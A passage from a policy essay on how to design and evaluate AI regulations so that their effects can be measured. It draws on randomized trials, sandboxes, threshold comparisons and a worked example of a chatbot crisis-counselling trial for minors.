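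The factories also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network several of the paper's authors belong to, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The paper itself shows a clear fall in water pollution but not in air pollution. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases just above the limit.

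Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their trial can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when auditors became eligible for accuracy pay, which suggests that the pay helped, but everyone in the reformed group became eligible at the same time. Another government that copied only the random assignment might not get the same results. Gujarat extended the reforms statewide in 2015 and now uses software to assign auditors. Its regulator later ran a second trial in the city of Surat, where half of 344 factories joined a market in pollution permits. Their emissions fell by 20 to 30 percent relative to the other half.

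Under Illinois's audit duty, as under Gujarat's old system, the company chooses and pays its auditor. A state could instead do as the trial did, assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Developers would finance the fund, and the second team would need access to the same version of the model. An AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

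The Gujarat reform, however, made no clear difference to the share of factories that submitted audits. In both halves of the trial, roughly three in ten submitted none in a given year, some for good reasons, such as having closed or not being covered. Better auditors won't fix every problem, and New York City's missing hiring audits would probably need a separate remedy too.

### The short-selling pilot

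The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tested removing a restriction on short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. For decades, regulators had restricted these sales when a share's price was falling. The SEC took the Russell 3000, an index of most large and medium-sized American companies, ranked its stocks by trading volume and chose every third one. From May 2005, traders could sell the chosen stocks, about 1,000 in all, short without the restriction, which still applied to the rest. The selection was not strictly random, but companies had no practical way to influence whether they were chosen.

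Short selling increased in the randomly chosen shares, while their daily price swings hardly changed, and in July 2007 the SEC lifted the short-selling restriction for all shares. After the financial crisis that followed, the SEC brought back a milder version in 2010, which applies after a share has fallen by 10 percent in a day. The pilot had measured the rule's effect in a fairly calm market, and choosing shares at random couldn't show what would happen in a panic. A trial of an AI rule could have the same weakness if AI models changed greatly soon after the trial ended.

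Researchers have since reused the pilot to study many other outcomes, including companies' accounting and investment. Each new test adds another chance of a false positive, so even a well-run trial can produce false findings if researchers keep testing new outcomes on the same data.

### Who can run a rigorous trial

Wiseman and Owen sort policy experiments by the level of government in charge and by rigor. A rigorous experiment starts with a hypothesis, varies the policy deliberately, controls for other influences, collects and publishes data, and leads to repeat tests. The table applies their scheme to these trials and to Race to the Top, a federal grant competition for state education reforms, which they call moderately rigorous because it required data but no control groups.

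| Government in charge | Little rigor | Moderate rigor | High rigor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly state | Most state AI laws | California's safety inspections | Gujarat's audit trial |
| National with state or local | Most joint programmes | Race to the Top | Randomized welfare waivers, Jobs-Plus |
| Mainly national | – | – | Federal safety inspections, short-selling pilot |

Wiseman and Owen argue that randomization generally conflicts with federalism, since it requires someone to assign policies and states prefer to choose their own. That is a good reason not to expect a lottery among the fifty states, but California and Gujarat each ran one within their own borders, where they already had the power to choose whom to inspect or to assign auditors. A state can do the same if a rule covers enough people or companies. A rule about hiring software could be suitable because thousands of employers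 use it, but a rule for the five to eight developers of the most capable models would cover too few.

National governments usually have more money and can require every site to record results in the same way. But they can also misuse a trial by giving promising policies to friendly states and risky ones to states they dislike. A public lottery would make that harder, and would have prevented much of the bias in the choice of sites for China's policy trials.

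### What a sandbox can show about a rule

Sandboxes spread from finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 for companies with new financial products. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, estimates the sandbox's effect on funding by using the entry of companies in successive groups. Companies that entered raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards than those that didn't, and their chance of raising any rose by about half.

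This is evidence that sandboxes help the companies in them. It doesn't show that their customers were better off, or that relaxed rules would be safe for everyone. Investors may have treated admission as a sign of the regulator's approval, and that sign would lose its value if every company got in. Some of the money they invested might otherwise have gone to companies outside the sandbox.

Utah's 2024 AI law set up a state office that can temporarily relax rules for companies testing AI products under supervision. One participant, Doctronic, uses AI to help patients with chronic conditions renew their prescriptions. Since January 2026, Texas has had a sandbox where developers can test AI systems for up to 36 months. ITIF's *States Should Move AI Pilot Programs from Siloed Tests to Statewide Deployment* (2026) praises both states for collecting real-world evidence on which to base later rules.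 It also praises Ohio, Connecticut and North Carolina, but their programmes mainly let government agencies try out AI tools. Regulators may learn from these programmes whether a tool is useful, but they will learn little about how a rule affects private companies.

Even in Utah and Texas, companies apply to take part, and that alone can make a sandbox look safer than it is. Levine described a similar problem with a federal programme for workplaces that volunteer to adopt certain safety practices. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a workplace must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. If 100 firms adopted the practices and they had no effect, some firms' injuries would still fall by chance. Only those firms would qualify, and the programme would appear to work. Similarly, a state that admits only AI companies with good safety records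 will probably see good records in its sandbox, whether or not the sandbox improves safety.

Supervision adds to the problem because a company that knows officials are watching may assign its best engineers to the product and have a person check every doubtful case. If the state then relaxes the rule for everyone, other companies will operate without that supervision. The trial would have measured the combined effect of relaxed rules and close supervision, much as China's trials combined a policy with extra spending.

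Reassuring results are also less informative when the numbers are small. If an AI system renews 1,000 prescriptions and no patient comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often similar patients come to harm when a doctor renews the prescription, and officials won't learn that from the sandbox unless someone collects the data. Without a comparison group, a sandbox has little rigor on Wiseman and Owen's scale, however carefully officials supervise it.

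### Learning what a legal duty means

Sandboxes are better suited to working out how a vague legal duty applies to a real product. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set one up, although the recent amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have changed many of the details. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that the act's duties are general, that technical standards are supposed to make them more specific, and that companies must then turn the standards into tests of their own software. When they wrote, the European Commission hadn't yet adopted the necessary standards.

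For example, the act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate. A company that sells software for screening job applicants might propose to measure how often the software agrees with experienced recruiters. The regulator might reply that the recruiters could be biased, and ask for separate error rates for men and women. Both would then know more about what the duty requires and what it costs to check. This kind of learning doesn't need a control group, because one well-documented case can show that a requirement is ambiguous or impossible to test.

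Deckenbrunnen and colleagues go further and argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary, because it gives regulators, companies and others room to negotiate what a duty should mean in practice. They warn against fixing the details too early. Their warning is reasonable for a new technology, but uncertainty also causes problems, such as the late AI releases in Europe that GovAI partly attributed to slow guidance on data protection law. The companies in a sandbox may also steer the interpretation towards what they already do, while their competitors and the people affected by the software have no say.

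Lessons from a sandbox also have to reach people outside it. According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, one company's experience is too weak a signal to change the law, so national authorities, standards bodies and the EU's AI Office have to combine the experience of many companies and pass it on to the Commission. A sandbox in every member state could help. If the Irish and Spanish authorities judged similar hiring software by different tests, their written reasons would show the Commission which words in the act need clarifying.

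## How to write AI rules whose effects can be measured

Nobody can say whether New York City's hiring law reduced bias, partly because the city collected no figures before it took effect. California's safety agency lost the chance for a true randomized trial because it didn't keep a list of the firms in its lottery. Officials could easily have avoided both mistakes while designing the programmes, but such mistakes are hard to fix afterwards.

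*Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) compares ordinary policy research to a drug trial in which patients choose between the medicine and the placebo. It argues that governments should assign some rules at random, including rules that companies must obey. Much of its advice is also useful when random assignment is impossible.

### A drafting procedure

Drafters who want to measure a rule's effects can take nine steps, roughly in this order. Each of the first eight guards against a different source of error.

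1. Name the outcome. Drafters should write into the statute which harm they want to reduce and which records will count it, such as hospital records of self-harm injuries at ages 13 to 17. Officials then can't present compliance as success, or switch to whichever measure happened to improve.

2. Collect data before the rule starts, both where it will apply and where it won't. Otherwise researchers can't separate a gap that the rule caused from one that already existed. Collection should begin before the bill passes if possible, because companies may change their products early.

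3. Share definitions across jurisdictions, as the federal crash-reporting order does for self-driving cars. This prevents differences in reporting from looking like differences in harm, and it lets small states pool their cases. States that don't plan to adopt the rule have little reason to collect the data, so someone may have to pay them.

4. Vary one provision at a time. If a state introduces age checks and a crisis protocol on the same day, evaluators can estimate only their combined effect. Stone and colleagues also warn that laws which look alike may differ too much in their provisions or enforcement for researchers to treat them as one policy. Two states could avoid this by passing the same text with a single difference. But if each provision probably has a small effect, it may be better to test the package first.

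5. Stagger the start dates, preferably by lottery. Staggering makes it less likely that researchers will mistake one national event for the rule's effect. Only a lottery also removes the bias that arises when the places with the fastest-growing problem act first.

6. Give outside researchers access to the data companies hold, such as which users got which version of a product. This stops companies from releasing only the figures that suit them. The law should specify what they must hand over, by when and with what privacy safeguards.

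7. Publish the analysis plan before anyone sees the results. This stops researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting the most striking. If a rule does nothing and researchers test it separately on 20 unrelated groups of users, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5 percent level (1 − 0.95²⁰).

8. Fund the evaluation in the same law, and pay an organization that neither enforces the rule nor profits from it. Otherwise the only studies may come from people with a stake in the answer. Abramowicz and colleagues add that a government can make publication a condition of the money, so that disappointing results don't disappear.

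9. Tie renewal to a review. This doesn't improve the estimate, but it makes it harder for legislators to ignore.

For the fifth step, Abramowicz and colleagues recommend randomizing at the smallest scale at which the groups don't affect each other. A government testing speed limits shouldn't give different limits to drivers on the same road, because fast and slow drivers would get in each other's way. It could give different limits to different towns, but it would then have only as many independent observations as there are towns, however many people drive in them.

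For the last step, they propose "self-executing" experiments, in which legislators decide in advance what will happen to the law after each possible result. Legislators who disagree about a rule's effects may both vote for such a trial, since each side expects the results to support its view. But the test of success may be too crude. A study with 80 percent power misses a real effect one time in five. If a law expired unless its evaluators found a significant benefit, a fifth of the useful rules would expire. It would be safer to end a rule only if the results exclude any benefit large enough to justify its cost, and otherwise to keep both the rule and the study going.

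Agencies that write detailed rules can do much of this themselves. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest that US agencies publish a "randomization impact statement" with each new rule, describing the trial they ran or explaining why they ran none. Acceptable reasons would include that the evidence is overwhelming, that the need to act is urgent, or that no trial would be informative. New York's planned AI office could publish such statements without waiting for a federal order.

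### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

When a lottery isn't possible, researchers can sometimes compare cases just above and just below a legal threshold, as in the earlier example of factories with 49 and 51 workers. Suppose a state imposes a safety duty on chatbots with at least 100,000 monthly users in the state. Researchers can plot complaints per 10,000 users against the number of users, fit a line on each side of the threshold, and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold. They call this a regression discontinuity design.

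To measure a rule's effect by comparing chatbots just above and just below its size threshold, regulators need many cases near the threshold, companies that can't choose which side they fall on, and no other rule that starts at the same size. Even then, the comparison measures the rule's effect on chatbots of about that size, and regulators may learn little from it about the largest ones.

Companies can spoil the comparison by staying below the threshold. For example, a state might have 100 companies just above it and 100 just below. In each group, 70 are careful and get 10 complaints per 10,000 users, while 30 are careless and get 20, so both groups average 13. When the state announces the rule, the 30 careless companies above the threshold limit sign-ups to get under it. The 70 companies still above it now average 10 complaints, while the 130 below average 14.6. The rule seems to have cut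 complaints by almost a third, although no company has made its product safer.

Researchers can check whether companies are staying below a user threshold to avoid a rule by counting the companies just above and just below it. A split of 130 to 70 would be suspicious. Drafters can prevent this by basing coverage on user numbers recorded before the bill was introduced.

An age threshold is harder to manipulate. If a rule protects users under 18, researchers can compare self-harm in the months just before and just after people's eighteenth birthdays. Teenagers who lie to a chatbot about their age will blur the comparison but can't change the date of birth in their medical records. Other things change at 18, such as the move to adult mental health services, so researchers should check whether self-harm changes similarly at 18 in states without the rule.

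### A worked example: chatbots and minors in crisis

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws requiring companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to help. Suppose several states are considering also requiring the chatbots to offer users under 18 an immediate conversation with a trained counsellor when they show signs of crisis. The offer might prevent injuries, or teenagers might learn not to mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot.

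The regulator, not the company, randomly divides minors' accounts into two groups. The first group gets the offer from 1 January 2028 and the second from 1 July 2029. Both groups keep the ordinary referral to a crisis line throughout, so the trial measures only the effect of the additional offer.

The same software checks both groups for signs of crisis and records the first sign in each account during 2028. Researchers then follow those accounts for six months. They use only the first sign because the chatbot's response may change what a teenager tells it later.

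The outcome is a suicide or a self-harm injury that needs hospital treatment. Hospital visits for suicidal thoughts alone shouldn't count, because counsellors will send some teenagers to hospital, which could make a good rule look harmful. The number of conversations with counsellors measures compliance. A state health agency would match accounts to hospital and death records and give researchers the data without names.

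All the inputs in this table are illustrative. The second row uses the earlier power calculation, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level.

| Illustrative input | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of teenagers accept the offer, and it prevents a quarter of injuries among them | 0.40 × 0.25 | 10% fewer injuries overall |
| A 10% reduction | 7.84 × 1.9 ÷ 0.1² | About 1,490 expected injuries per group |
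| 5% of accounts with a recorded crisis are followed by an injury within six months | 1,490 ÷ 0.05 | 29,800 such accounts per group |
| The agency can match 60% of injuries to accounts | 29,800 ÷ 0.60 | About 49,700 per group, or 99,300 in total |
| 2% of minors' accounts show signs of crisis in a year | 99,300 ÷ 0.02 | About 5 million minors' accounts |

Few states would have five million such accounts, so several would need to run the trial together. A state with one million could detect only reductions of about 22 percent or more in the same period.

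States could instead draw lots for start dates and apply the duty to every minor in the state at once. This would be simpler for companies, but it would almost certainly fail to detect the effect. Suppose that a fifth of teenagers' self-harm injuries follow a crisis that a chatbot recorded. Preventing 10 percent of those would reduce the state's total by only 2 percent. Suppose also that the yearly percentage change in this total varies among states with a standard deviation of 8 points. Then:

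states needed in each group = 2 × (2.80 × 8 ÷ 2)² ≈ 251

The study would need about 500 states to reliably detect the expected effect. With six states in each group, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is about 13 percent (2.80 × 8 × √(2/6)), more than six times the expected one.

One likely failure of the trial by accounts is that a company gives the offer to everyone, leaving no comparison group, perhaps because it fears a lawsuit over a teenager in the later group. The law would have to protect companies from liability for following the schedule, though not for anything else that went wrong. Starting in 2027, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will require chatbots to escalate severe or repeated crises, so these states might need to amend their laws before joining the trial.

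The two groups would also stop being comparable if a company improved its detection of crises only in the first group. Regulators could check for this by comparing the number of first crises recorded in each group, which should be about the same if the lottery was fair. Some teenagers will open a second account and land in the other group. Abramowicz and colleagues recommend counting such people in the group they were first assigned to, then correcting for the dilution of the measured effect. This requires companies to recognize that both accounts belong to one person, which they often can't do. The trial also won't include teenagers who pass as adults, and the duty may not reach them later either.

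Companies that know officials are watching may handle every crisis more carefully during the trial. Both groups would then be safer than usual, and the offer might look less useful than it would in an ordinary year. Researchers could check for this by comparing the later group's injury rate with the rate before 2028.

### Objections to randomizing a rule

Under this plan, two sixteen-year-olds in the same town would have different legal protection because of a lottery. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that US courts generally let a law treat people differently if it has a rational basis for doing so and doesn't discriminate against a protected group, and that learning whether a policy works is a rational basis. They cite *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a challenge to welfare experiments, in which Judge Henry Friendly wrote that equal protection doesn't force a state "to do nothing or plunge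 into statewide action". A later court could disagree, and one legal commentator thought the need to learn should justify unequal treatment only while the policy's value is uncertain.

The objection also has a moral version. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a parliament that settles its disagreement over abortion by banning it only for women born in even years. He thought such "checkerboard" laws wrong because the legislature applies a principle to some people and rejects it for others. Abramowicz and colleagues answer that in a real trial one principle, the need for information, justifies the treatment of both groups. That seems right, but only if the legislature intends to use the information. If states stagger a duty because companies want them to, and nobody studies the result, Dworkin's objection applies.

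Withholding a possible protection from children in crisis is harder to defend. Abramowicz and colleagues think the case for a trial is strongest when nobody knows which policy is better, and they wouldn't randomize something already known to work, such as parachutes. Everyone must therefore still get the ordinary referral. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early if the offer is clearly helping or harming. If there are too few counsellors for every user in 2028, some teenagers will have to wait even without a trial, and a lottery is a fair way to choose who waits.

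Abramowicz and colleagues argue that a state may impose a rule on a random part of the population without the consent that medical experiments require, if it could rightly impose the rule on everyone. Requiring consent would also favour existing law, since people would volunteer for a more lenient rule but rarely for a stricter one. Their argument is only about who has to follow which rule, so researchers who want to link a teenager's chatbot account to hospital records would still need separate legal authority and perhaps the family's agreement.

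Companies with a stake in the result would supply much of the data. Abramowicz and colleagues acknowledge that businesses in a trial may misreport to influence policy. They think this is less likely when there are many businesses, because each has little effect on the outcome, but a few companies dominate the chatbot market. The regulator should therefore assign the accounts, and the injury data should come from hospital records. The company would still control the record of crises, so outsiders should test the detection software with sample messages.

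Trials are unsuitable for studying some harms. No government should let randomly chosen developers skip their protections against biological weapons, and such a trial would reveal little anyway because catastrophes are so rare. Abramowicz and colleagues' list of acceptable reasons for not running a trial covers such cases. Regulators can still randomize without removing protections, for example by letting an auditor choose at random which of a developer's safety claims to retest. This would give a fair estimate of how many claims are correct, even with only five developers.

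### Whether to wait for evidence

If some AI rules can't be tested in advance, legislators have to decide how much evidence to demand before acting. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence should guide policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Among other things, they favour testing before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

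Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for evidence can delay action, as when tobacco and fossil fuel companies used them to put off regulation. A high standard of proof also leads governments to neglect harms that are new or hard to measure, and AI companies hold much of the information needed to meet that standard. Casper and colleagues still want more evidence, and they list 15 goals for regulation that would produce it, including independent risk assessments and incident reports.

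The two papers therefore agree about much of what governments should do first. A duty to report incidents is fairly cheap, and the reports are useful even if they show that a risk is small. It is harder to decide what to do about costly restrictions whose benefits nobody has measured.

Waiting for evidence is reasonable when someone can name the study that would provide it and the date it will finish. The results of the chatbot trial are due in the second half of 2029, so a legislator could reasonably wait for them before making the counsellor offer permanent. But statistical proof that a developer rule prevents catastrophes could, by the earlier calculation, take thousands of years, so insisting on it is in practice a decision not to regulate. For those rules, legislators will have to rely on laboratory tests, near misses and estimates of cost.

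Between these cases, a trial is often better than either waiting or passing a permanent rule. Abramowicz and colleagues argue that governments should need less evidence to start a trial than to adopt a permanent policy, since a trial affects fewer people for less time and produces more information. A trial also partly addresses Casper and colleagues' worry, because it protects some people while the evidence comes in. And it sets a date by which evidence is due, so opponents can't ask for more research indefinitely.

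### What Congress could leave open

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would create duties on transparency and critical safety incidents for the most advanced models, protect whistleblowers, and provide for independent organizations to verify developers' safety. The GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license those organizations. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)).

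The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of these models, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because of its broad preemption.

It has not become law. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The bill's duties vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*,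 2026). Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again under Democratic majorities.

The next Congress could choose among several arrangements, which would leave researchers with different comparisons.

| Federal option | What states could vary | What researchers could compare | Main weakness for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
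| Minimum standard | Stricter rules | States at the minimum and states above it | Doesn't show whether the minimum works |
| Full preemption | Nothing in the covered area | Earlier years or other countries | Other national changes can look like the law's effect |
| Preemption that expires | Nothing until it ends | Afterwards, states that act and states that don't | Congress may extend it |
| Waivers tied to evaluation | Whatever federal officials approve | People or companies with and without the waiver | Depends on officials who insist on good studies |

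A federal agency could still run experiments if federal law fully preempted state AI rules. It could phase in a national chatbot rule by lottery, much as the SEC tested its short-selling rule, and the trial could include more accounts than one run by any group of states. Congress would have to order the trial or allow an agency to run it. Otherwise the rule would apply to everyone on the same day, as Europe's data protection law did, and researchers would have the same difficulty measuring its effects.

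A temporary preemption of state AI rules could be useful if the federal government used the time to collect data. Three years of incident reports under one definition would give states the baseline they now lack. When the preemption ended, some states could adopt stricter rules, and researchers could compare those states with the rest. Researchers would need access to the reports, and states would have to believe that the preemption would end. If they expected Congress to renew it, few would prepare a rule worth testing. Three years without state rules also would not create the contest that Callander and Harstad describe, because Congress would have no state results to choose from.

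For developer rules, the choice among these options matters less for learning than the debate over states as laboratories suggests. The same few companies offer the same models in every state, so regulators would have little to compare under any of the options. The main reasons to let states set stricter developer rules are safety and the states' ability to act when Congress doesn't.

Preemption could block trials of use rules, depending on where Congress draws the line. The June draft targeted laws on AI development, but a company might argue that a duty to change how its chatbot answers a suicidal teenager regulates the model itself. If a court agreed, the states couldn't run the chatbot trial until the preemption expired. Congress could avoid this by explicitly exempting rules on how companies offer AI to the public.

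A federal minimum standard combined with waivers would preserve the most useful comparisons. States could test stricter use rules without federal approval. A state that doubted a federal provision could ask to suspend it for a randomly chosen half of the companies or accounts it covers, if the potential harm was minor enough for a trial. This would test the minimum itself, which states can't do if they may only add to it. Federal officials would have to reject proposals without a sound evaluation plan, so they would need to be more selective than they were with welfare reform proposals.
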